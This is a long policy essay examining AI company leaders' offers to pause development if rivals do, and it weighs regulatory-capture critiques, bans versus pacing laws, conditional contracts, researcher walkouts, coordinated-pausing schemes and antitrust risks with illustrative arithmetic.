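In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that government is slow and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army cuts down his forest. The comparison fits government's speed, but it flatters Anthropic, because the hobbits had no part in cutting down the forest, whereas Anthropic is helping to build the technology it wants governments to address.

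### Regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as an industry co-opting the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve private over public welfare. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives the standard example in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). American airlines won over the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency meant to control them, and in 40 years it never approved a new major long-distance airline. Carney, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), thinks that the AI companies don't need to capture anything because they are creating the regulations themselves.

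Critics on the left have a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". According to the Associated Press, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei that a few commercially aligned companies must not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has his own interest, since Cohere would probably not be one of those companies.

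Rules can protect large companies even when everyone must obey them. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 50% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply. He argues that the warnings would make an incredibly dumb corporate plot, and that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at big AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Amodei, for example, was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

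These replies refute the idea that the companies invented the danger, but they do not show that the companies' remedies are free of self-interest. A leader can be right about a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits his company. The second reply also applies better to the warnings than to the offers to stop. Amodei has warned about AI for a decade, but Anthropic first offered to stop in June 2026, five months before it sold shares to the public.

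The capture charge fits some of the companies' requests better than others. An approval process could keep small competitors out while the leaders carried on, and a broad antitrust exemption could let the leaders agree on prices as well as safety. The charge fits a pause in frontier training less well, because that would restrain the leaders first and give everyone behind them time to catch up. But a pause in all AI training would let the company in front keep its lead, go on selling its current models and save the cost of the next one.

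That possibility makes the leader's motives less admirable but his offer more believable, since a company that expects to profit from a joint stop has a reason to want one. The charge of capture therefore partly contradicts the charge of deflection, because a company seeking capture hopes to get what it asks for, while one that is deflecting names a condition it expects to fail. A critic can accuse Anthropic of both, but only about different requests, for example by calling the global pause an excuse and the domestic rules a way to keep out competitors.

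### Who should set the pace

Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a summary of his argument, Karpf says that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He therefore thinks the public should not rely on the industry to restrain itself, however good its leaders' intentions.

Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors have power because the government put them there and can impose enormous fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation have no such backing. He also asks who would pay them. If Anthropic's backers matched the industry's salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they are checking. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn,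 many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

Amodei can reply that he asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory from the start and included them in his November outline for a law. Karpf's point about penalties is then an argument for passing the law quickly, and Amodei agrees with it. They still disagree about who should write the law. Karpf thinks Amodei consistently favours regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage by requiring everyone to do what Anthropic already does.

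An innocent explanation is that a company that adopts a practice because it thinks it necessary will want others to adopt it too. The two explanations differ in what they imply about rules that Anthropic does not already follow. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with AI research, while Anthropic waits 14 days. That counts against Karpf's explanation, though the longer wait would also apply to every American rival.

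### The stock market listing

In September, Karpf wrote of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Other cynics, as Alexander describes them, think the warnings are advertising, on the theory that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to run your business. Their accusation implies that the companies are exaggerating the danger, whereas Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says but puts it second to his commercial ambitions.

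Anthropic could answer Karpf with the argument it uses to justify building AI at all, that a careful company needs money to stay near the frontier. It could also point out that soon after the listing it announced a delay to its next model, and lost part of its lead as a result. But nearly any commercial decision can be defended as a way of preserving influence. OpenAI postponed its own listing and stayed near the frontier, so going public in 2026 was evidently not the only way to stay there.

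The economist Tyler Cowen offers a more generous explanation, but one still awkward for the leaders. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be best off if their own company won, and that each distrusts the others with very powerful AI. He thinks they worry about safety but worry more about losing. He says the variable to watch is spending on computing power, which has kept growing throughout the talk of a pause.

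That spending is consistent with either a sincere conditional offer or a hollow one, but Cowen's account predicts which kind such a leader would make. If he mainly fears that somebody else will win, a verified stop by everyone would remove that fear, so he can offer one honestly, though he will insist on strict proof and will not go first. If he mainly wants to win, a general stop would prevent that, so his offer is probably hollow.

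### Critics who find the offers too weak

Some critics complain that the leaders don't offer what is being demanded of them. Mowshowitz calls even the best of Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while also racing to the top on safety. Häggström, who compared the industry to a driver in fog near a cliff, wants it to stop, but Amodei has offered to slow down a little.

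Amodei replies that operating carefully can make the risks very small, so slowing down is enough. Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, the critics are asking for more than safety requires. If he is wrong, slowing down mostly postpones the danger, though it also leaves more time to discover the mistake.

Answering a demand for a ban with an offer of pacing is closer to refusal than to deflection in the sense above, because no company can ban superintelligence by itself. But any leader could publicly endorse a ban today, and one who answers a request to do so by talking about China is avoiding something he could do alone.

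### "Very low", but "we should try"

In a post of 6 December, quoted by International Business Times, Amodei backed a global pause but put its chances at "very low", which at first looks like an admission of deflection. In September he had already ranked a full pause as the hardest of the agreements governments might reach. So he set a condition he expects to fail, which is the second of the three tests.

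However, a leader's low estimate of the chance that rivals would stop is not evidence of bad faith. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who has no AI company to defend, told the Associated Press that the coordination needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world. It would be easier to suspect a leader of misleading people if they claimed that China would probably join.

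Trying to bring about a pause can be worthwhile even if the chance of success is small. Suppose that a serious effort would raise the chance of a lasting global pause from 2% to 4%, and that such a pause would cut the risk of AI killing everyone from 10% to 5%. The effort would then lower the overall risk by 0.02 × 0.05, or a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average. The figures are invented, but a leader who thinks extinction is a serious possibility can't consistently treat a low chance of success as a reason to do little.

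But the same odds make the offer cheap. If stopping would cost a company $500 billion and the chance of having to stop is 2%, the offer's expected cost is $10 billion. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected cost is $50 million. The less likely the condition, the easier it is for an insincere leader to make the offer, so most of the statement's significance lies in the words "we should try".

Trying would mean persuading the parties that haven't agreed to pause. Like Beijing, Washington has not offered to pause, and Amodei can reach American officials much more easily than Chinese ones. He could ask them to propose a joint pause, and say how long it should last and what proof would satisfy him. He could also say what China would get for joining, such as easier access to chips while the pause held. In November he applauded the two governments' incident hotline and called for talks with China,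 but he insisted on "holding the line on export controls". Most of his requests to Congress support the other plan in his December post, in which democracies hold China back and slow themselves down by about as much as that allows.

His November essay raises a further doubt. A week before he wrote "yes, we should do it", he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, and China's participation would remove only one of the three reasons he gave. Perhaps he thinks a year or two of delay is worth it anyway, as his September essay suggests, but he did not explain the change.

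Amodei has made some effort, so his offer is not entirely deflection, but the effort so far is small compared with what he says is at stake. He made the offer only in December, and what he does about it in the following months will be better evidence than his earlier actions.

### What others have done with the statements

An offer to stop if all rivals stop can have effects that the leader making it did not intend. Even when sincere, it can relieve pressure on the company by giving an interviewer a quotable answer and a worried employee a reason to stay. It also leaves a public record that other people can use, even if the leader did not mean it.

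Legislators have begun to use that record. Congressman Ted Lieu tied the July letter to a proposed "kill switch" bill, The Next Web reported. The signatories had asked for help developing tools, not for that law, so they are free to oppose it. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and would have to explain why if they opposed a bill to ensure that somebody can shut AI down. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, said that senators from both parties had also started to advance forms of oversight within days of Amodei's September essay. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that same week, so the essay may not have prompted the senators.

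Karpf argued against Amodei's plan by quoting Amodei's own admission that commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. He agreed with it and concluded that the government should regulate companies like Anthropic without letting them shape the rules. Because Amodei had already conceded the point about incentives, Karpf did not have to defend it first.

The administration has drawn the opposite lesson from the same statements. Sacks took the companies' alarm as a reason for them to act and for the government to hold back. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that the companies were "begging the government to regulate them". Their leaders had tried to give the government part of the responsibility, but the White House gave them a voluntary accord, which left that responsibility with the companies.

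Critics can hold a leader only to what he has said. A senator questioning Amodei at a hearing could ask what he has done since 6 December to bring about the pause he endorsed. A senator questioning Altman would first have to ask whether OpenAI would stop if its rivals did.

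## Whether the offer commits its makers to a binding prohibition

An offer to stop if every rival stops has no legal force. It could still commit a leader in a weaker sense, if he cannot oppose a ban that stops everyone without contradicting his own reasons for building AI.

### What the builder-first argument implies about a ban

The builder-first argument rests on the premise that someone will build superintelligence anyway, and an enforced prohibition would make that premise false. If the law bound OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers as well as Anthropic, Anthropic would have no careless rival to outrun or influence, so the argument would give it no reason to build superintelligence or to oppose the law.

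A leader who has no reason to oppose a ban has a reason to support one only if they also believe that superintelligence would be dangerous if somebody built it now. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which expresses at least part of that belief.

A leader who offers to join a verifiable stop has already assumed that enforcement can work, so he can't easily reject a ban checked by the same inspectors on the ground that others would cheat. This is a problem for anyone who defends the argument by restating its premise as a claim that someone will build superintelligence even under a ban, which would then hold back only the developers who obey it. The leader could say that cheating gets easier the longer a ban lasts. That is probably true as training methods improve, but it is an objection only to long bans.

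A company can build AI today and campaign for a ban on it without contradicting itself, much as a government can keep its missiles while negotiating to scrap them. A company is inconsistent if it gives the race as its reason for building and then, without offering another reason, opposes a law that would end the race.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race, and a careless one has a 30% chance. The careful developer wins 60% of the time if it races. Under a ban, someone completes a secret project with probability *c*, and that project has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because its staff are working in a hurry and can't ask outsiders for help. The total risk is then:

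- 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18% if the careful developer races;
- 30% if it quits and the others carry on;
- *c* × 40% if a ban stops everyone except the cheats.

The ban is safer than racing when 0.40*c* is less than 0.18, so it is the safest choice as long as *c*, its chance of failing, is below 45%. The builder-first argument is right that the careful developer should not quit alone, since 18% is lower than 30%, but it leaves out the ban.

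Changing the assumptions moves the threshold:

| Assumption changed | Risk from racing | Ban is safer if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.45 |
| The careful developer wins only 30% of the time | 24% | 0.60 |
| The careful developer's own risk is 2% | 13.2% | 0.33 |
| After a ban that holds, someone builds lawfully at a 10% risk | 18% | 0.27 |
| A secret project always ends in catastrophe | 18% | 0.18 |

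If nobody learns how to make superintelligence safer during a ban, most of the danger remains when the ban ends and someone can build it lawfully. A longer ban also has more time to fail. With a 5% chance each year that a secret project succeeds, *c* passes 0.45 during the twelfth year.

Nobody knows what *c* would be. It is separate from the chance that governments would agree to a ban at all, which Amodei thinks is very low for a global pause. A ban that governments are unlikely to adopt could still work well if they did adopt it. Amodei also doubts that a pause would last, which is relevant to whether a ban would work. But an open collapse is less dangerous than a secret project. If the parties walk out and start racing again, the risk returns to about 18%, unless better chips have meanwhile made the race faster or brought in more competitors.

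In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they build. That is a fair objection to treating the 10% as fixed. But a ban would also change the odds, so choosing between a ban and continued development still requires some view of how much each would change them.

### Cheating by authoritarian states

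Leaders who resist a prohibition need premises beyond the builder-first argument, and Amodei has stated his. In an interview for "Sunday Morning" on 13 September (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), Jo Ling Kent asked him about a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence. She said the bill would punish companies and individuals much as the law punishes people who illegally develop nuclear weapons, with prison terms of up to 20 years and a "death penalty" for companies.

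Amodei replied that a complete ban was not the right approach, according to the Chinese transcript in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* (龙玥, 2026). He argued that people would never get the medical cures and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would develop the technology anyway. He could not see how never building it could be a stable solution.

His worry about other countries is a strong objection to the bill by itself. The bill, unveiled on 23 September, would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An American department could not police a laboratory in China. If Chinese developers carried on, the bill would take the American companies out of the race, but the premise that someone will build superintelligence anyway would be as true as before.

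But Sanders wanted more than an American ban. Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* (2026) reported on the day of the interview that he had called on world leaders to negotiate a halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. To oppose an international agreement, Amodei has to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. China's refusal would be a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to refuse to negotiate.

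To address the fear of being left behind, Lifland would have American developers resume if talks with China fail. A treaty could similarly release every party if inspectors caught one of them building. This would limit the damage from detected cheating, but not from a secret project that nobody discovers until it has succeeded, which is the case *c* measures.

Amodei also fears that an authoritarian state with superintelligence would dominate the others even if it kept the AI under control. The worked example leaves this out. One way to add it is to count domination as half as bad as a catastrophe, and to assume that a secret project always belongs to an authoritarian state, as do half the careless winners of an open race. The expected harm from a secret project then rises from 40% to 70% of a catastrophe, and the expected harm from racing rises from 18% to 25%. With these figures, the ban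 is better when *c* is below about 0.36, instead of 0.45.

The fear of authoritarian states makes a ban harder to justify, but it isn't decisive, because those states might also win an open race. It would be decisive for someone confident that democracies would win such a race and that a ban would be widely evaded.

### Benefits forgone

Amodei's argument about cures is partly personal. He told Kent that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before a new drug raised the cure rate from around 40% to 95%. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people would die because of each year of delay, even if China agreed to a ban.

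How much this counts against a ban depends on the ban's terms. The Casar–Sanders bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently, so Amodei can reasonably say that people would never get the benefits only superintelligence could provide. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that lasts until scientists and the public are satisfied, which would delay those benefits but might not prevent them permanently. Neither proposal would end all medical uses of AI. Companies could keep selling today's models, and under the Statement they could also train better ones that fell short of superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

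A rough calculation shows how large the lost benefits must be to outweigh the reduction in risk. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a fifth of those deaths and a ban delays it by ten years, the delay leads to 120 million deaths. With *c* at 0.2, the ban cuts the risk of catastrophe in the worked example from 18% to 8%. Assuming a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive and nothing goes wrong after the ban ends, that saves 800 million lives on average. This is more than the roughly 600 million lives lost to the delay if superintelligence could have prevented every death in those ten years.

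If *c* is 0.4, the ban cuts the risk by only two percentage points, or 160 million lives. The delay would then lose more lives than it saved if superintelligence could have prevented just over a quarter of deaths. The benefits of superintelligence therefore matter most when a ban would reduce the risk only a little, either because people would cheat or because the risk was small to begin with. Counting future people would favour the ban, since extinction would prevent all their lives while a delay would not.

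Some people would still put more weight on identifiable patients dying now than on a chance of extinction. The arithmetic can't resolve that moral disagreement, but a leader who takes this view should say so, because it is also a reason against the general pause he offers to join.

### Confidence that AI can be built safely

The remaining premise is that a careful developer can build powerful AI safely. In November Amodei wrote that the risks can never be exactly zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". If the risk is very small even without a ban, a ban would give up the benefits of AI while reducing the risk very little.

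Lifland disagrees about how long this would take. He thinks getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Overall, he wants to prevent anyone from building AI that threatens human existence until they know how to do it safely, which is close to what the Statement asks for.

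A ban like the Statement's would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Someone who expects to be able to build superintelligence safely should also expect to be able to convince other scientists eventually. Amodei's confidence is therefore a reason to expect such a ban to be short rather than a reason to oppose it.

He could reply that the consensus might never come, however good the evidence. Scientists often disagree for decades, and the Statement doesn't specify how many of them would have to agree. Opponents of AI could also keep public support low for reasons that have little to do with safety. A treaty could fix these defects by naming the tests a developer must pass and the body that would judge the results.

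A deeper objection is that developers may have to build a powerful model to learn how to control it. In September Amodei called current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight", unlike the weak models of 2023. By the same reasoning, researchers might need models close to superintelligence to learn how to control superintelligence. A prohibition would permit many of these models, so researchers could study them for as long as they liked. But they could not test their methods on superintelligence itself, and a ban that required proof of safety beforehand might require evidence that developers could get only by breaking the ban. Supporters of a ban might answer that if nobody can tell whether superintelligence is safe until it exists, that is the best reason not to build it.

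### How far pacing falls short of a prohibition

In September Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A prohibition would halt at least the progress that leads to superintelligence. The table compares what leaders have offered with what supporters of a ban have asked for.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would end it | Legal force |
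|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing law | Use of a new model to improve later ones; training or release that the government blocks | 60 to 90 days per model at first | A government agency, which could also extend the wait | Binding in the US if Congress passed it |
| Anthropic's June offer | Training, or part of its growth | Temporarily | The parties, by terms agreed beforehand | None |
| Amodei's December pause | AI development worldwide | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
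| Casar–Sanders bill | Superintelligence, and advanced AI until safeguards exist | Permanently for superintelligence | Congress, by repealing the law | US law with prison terms, as Kent described it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Until its two conditions are met | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | A prohibition, with no stated penalties |

Amodei opposes a ban, but he is closer to the campaigners on legal force than that suggests. The law he proposes would let the government block training, and it would also prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company", and he makes no exception for a company whose rivals do it. This would limit one way of reaching superintelligence,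 and he would write it into law whether or not China agreed.

But such a law would only regulate the pace of development, not prohibit superintelligence. A developer could still reach it, provided that people stayed involved and waited the required time between models. Common Dreams reported on 1 December that AI safety experts thought Amodei's proposal would still allow dangerous progress. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

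The two approaches also place the burden of proof differently. Under Amodei's plan, a company may train a model unless the government finds that it presents an unacceptable risk. Under the Statement, nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it probably would be for a system nobody has built before, only Amodei's plan would let the company proceed.

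A strict regulator could narrow this gap. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and he told Kent that outside evaluators could say how fast they can keep up, which might help set the speed limit. If evaluators reported that they could not keep up with the next model at all, an agency that believed them would have to keep extending the wait. That would in practice be a prohibition, at least on using the model for research. Amodei has not said whether he would accept this, and his assurance that pacing does not mean halting suggests that he doesn't expect it to happen.

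Amodei and Lifland differ more on how long the delay should last. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while Lifland wants many years. If making superintelligence safe took ten years, a two-year delay would leave developers eight years short. Amodei would need either to extend the delay or to show that AI can do most of the safety research in the time available.

Amodei's plan and the Statement also differ on who decides. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. He told Kent that he didn't want people to feel that a few companies were doing as they pleased. But his plan would let companies keep developing more capable models while people deliberate, whereas the Statement would make them wait for the outcome.

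The other leaders' proposals have similar gaps. Altman's rising ceiling on how smart superintelligence may get resembles a prohibition because it would cap capability itself, but it is based on the assumption that superintelligence will exist. The joint AGI project Hassabis wants could go ahead after a ban ended or under an exception to it, but it is not an agreement to refrain from building AGI.

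Anthropic's June offer covers the right kind of act, since a pause would stop training. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) singles out the United States and China among the countries whose companies would have to join. A prohibition would also need both countries and much of the same inspection. Once they had made these arrangements for a pause, extending them would be far easier than starting from nothing. But Anthropic offered only a temporary stop, and a company can fully honour that offer while opposing every proposal to make the stop permanent.

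### Amodei's November and December statements

Six days before he endorsed a global pause that included China, in the post that International Business Times quoted, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His November statement reads like a rejection of the pause he endorsed in December.

The word "undesirable" is harder to explain than "infeasible." In ordinary speech, something with a very low chance of success is infeasible, and people sometimes try for such things anyway. But nobody should try to bring about a pause that would make the world worse.

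Amodei may have had different pauses in mind. The first reason he gave in November was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument against a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone, and in December he again rejected both. On this reading, "undesirable" applied to any pause that left China out. But his other reasons were the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, and neither depends on who joins the pause. The sentence itself also refers to stopping or pausing in general.

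The length of the stop is a better explanation. Both of those other reasons are strong objections to never building powerful AI but weak objections to a short delay. If superintelligence would prevent a fifth of all deaths, about 24 million more people would die because of a two-year pause, but a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points would save about as many. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Unless he thinks the risk was tiny to begin with, his views make a short global pause desirable, so the December statement fits what he wrote in September better than the November sentence does.

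This would also explain why Amodei rejected the Casar–Sanders bill. He objected to never building the technology, which is compatible with supporting a pause of a year or two. But in November he called "stopping or pausing" undesirable, and pausing is temporary. Either he worded this too broadly or he changed his mind within a week. Lifland had quoted and criticised the November sentence on 1 December, and Amodei may have been responding to critics like him, though he doesn't say so in the published extracts of his post.

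The reports also conflict over what he expects a pause to achieve. In Reuters' account, a global pause would gain at least an extra year or two. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) instead links that gain to the broader slowdown he considers more realistic, and only in an optimistic scenario. It reports a smaller chance of gaining more. If EconoTimes is right, it is unclear how much longer a full pause would have to last to be worth the extra difficulty of negotiating it.

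His two statements can therefore be reconciled if he opposes a long stop and any stop without China, but supports a short one that includes everybody. That position is much weaker than a prohibition. By accepting a verified global pause, he has given up the objection that others would carry on building, at least while the pause holds. His remaining differences with people who want a ban are over how long a stop should last and who may end it, and his December post does not commit him to their view on either point.

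## How a spoken offer could become a binding agreement

When Amodei endorsed a global pause on 6 December, he did not say how long it should last, which work would stop or who could restart it. Until somebody supplies such terms, nobody can accept the offer or break it. A usable commitment has to specify:

- the parties, by name or by a test such as how much computing power they own;
- the act, meaning exactly which work stops;
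- the trigger that starts the stop;
- the check that shows whether everyone is complying;
- the penalty for cheating;
- the rule for resuming, including who decides.

The table rewrites Amodei's remark in this form. The terms in the last column are invented, and he might reject all of them.

| Element | What Amodei wrote | Terms that a rival could accept or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | "truly global", with China included | Eight named developers and the US and Chinese governments |
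| Act | A "pause" | No training run above an agreed size, and no use of unreleased models to develop stronger ones |
| Trigger | Not stated | 30 days after the last party signs |
| Check | "verifiable" | Evaluators inside each developer, and a count of advanced chips in both countries |
| Penalty | Not stated | Each developer forfeits a $5 billion deposit |
| Resuming | Not stated | After 12 months, or at once if inspectors confirm that a party has cheated |

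The terms also depend on one another. A heavy penalty needs an accurate check, because an honest company won't put down a $5 billion deposit if inspectors might wrongly accuse it. With a 2% chance of a false finding, it would lose $100 million on average. Without a rule for resuming, a company that suspects cheating must either ignore it or restart alone and risk having the others accuse it of cheating.

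Anthropic acknowledged in June that the parties would have to settle such terms beforehand, but it proposed none. Scientific American reported that the company pointed to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more specific. It listed the missiles each side had to destroy, gave them three years to do it, and let each station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Either side could leave on six months' notice. The treaty set no fine for cheating, so each government relied on the threat of building missiles again. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation.

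### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract binds nobody until enough parties have signed it. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. If such a contract required its signers to stop training, a company could sign it without the risk of stopping alone.

In the earlier two-company examples, each company gets 4 if both stop and 2 if both race, and a company that stops alone gets 0. If the contract takes effect only when both have signed, a company that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs and 2 if the rival refuses. A company that refuses gets 2 either way. A company therefore loses nothing by signing, however little it trusts its rival to sign. Without a contract, stopping made sense only if the company thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to stop.

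This works even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as the contract punishes cheating. Racing while the rival stops is worth 5 there and stopping together is worth 4, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 is enough to make a signatory comply. But the contract won't work on a company whose leader would rather race than see everyone stop, as Zuckerberg apparently would.

Someone still has to decide how many companies must sign before the contract takes effect. If every rival must sign, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 named countries, and 30 years later it still has no legal force. If four signatures out of five are enough, each company may hold out in the hope of being the one left free to continue. A contract could discourage this by requiring signatures from the companies most able to exploit a pause and making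 the rest optional.

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed another improvement, paying signers a bonus if the contract fails to attract enough signatures. A company that expected the others to refuse would then have a reason to sign. But the bonus would have to be very large to matter to a frontier developer.

### A conditional walkout by researchers

Researchers could also make a conditional commitment without waiting for their employers. Under a 2026 proposal for a work stoppage, they would pledge to walk away from work on more capable models for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the leading companies pledged the same. It would work in stages:

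1. A survey asks researchers what terms they would accept.
2. A website collects conditional pledges and publishes the total for each company, without naming the company.
3. If the totals reach the threshold, the stoppage begins.

The proposal provisionally lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Walking away could mean taking unpaid leave, or coming to work but working only on safety. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things.

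The proposal says who would take part, what they would do, and what would start and end the stoppage, but it leaves the numbers blank. It is weaker on verification and penalties. The website would have to confirm where people work without exposing them to their employers, and only their colleagues' opinion would make them walk out. Those who did could lose their jobs, and researchers in China could face worse. A foreign researcher who lost a job while on a US work visa might have only 60 days to find another sponsor.

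The July letter suggests that recruiting enough people would be hard. Signing it carried no obligations, yet many signatories stayed anonymous and hardly anyone from Musk's xAI signed. One reader of the walkout proposal estimated that the less trusted developers were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage would need xAI researchers to take part.

Researchers also lose leverage as AI systems take over more of their work. The proposer accepts that it may soon be too late for a walkout to make a large difference, but thinks even a failed attempt would be useful, because if few researchers were willing to pledge, that would be evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

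### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a different trigger. Developers would pause when any one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
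2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause. In the third, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who notifies all of them when a model fails a test. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

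A single failure is enough to start a pause, so this scheme is much more likely to take effect than an offer that depends on every rival stopping. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is about 41%.

OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August 2026 resembled the first two steps, but no agreement required Google DeepMind or Anthropic to pause similar work.

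The scheme also gives developers a reason not to look for danger, since a failed test can halt their work. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests, and suggest whistleblower programmes or contracts that make developers liable for doing so. They don't specify how dangerous a capability must be, or how similar another model must be, before its developer has to pause. A rival could exploit either gap. A developer would also have to restrict access to similar models it had already released, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

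### Why an agreement might be illegal

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. But some kinds are illegal outright, including plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A company can face a fine of $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

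Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, refusing to accept that competition itself was the problem. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, thinks this case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

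The legal risk depends on what the companies do together:

| Form of coordination | Likely risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each company slows by its own decision | Very low, even if its rivals do the same |
| Sharing information about an attack or a dangerous flaw | Low, unless they also exchange prices or release plans |
| Setting common tests and safety standards | Moderate, and higher if the standards shut out smaller rivals |
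| Agreeing to delay releases | High, because customers wait longer for better products |
| Agreeing to cap or stop training | High, because it resembles a limit on output |

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, seeking to represent paying customers across the country. They claim that the leaders' public replies to Amodei on 12 September were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking the government for regulation.

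The public replies look like weak evidence of an agreement, since Hassabis endorsed only a "direction" and nobody accepted a particular limit. Private talks could matter more. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that by mid-September OpenAI had been in discussions with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Talking about safety is not illegal, but a court would want to know whether the companies also discussed how fast to develop AI.

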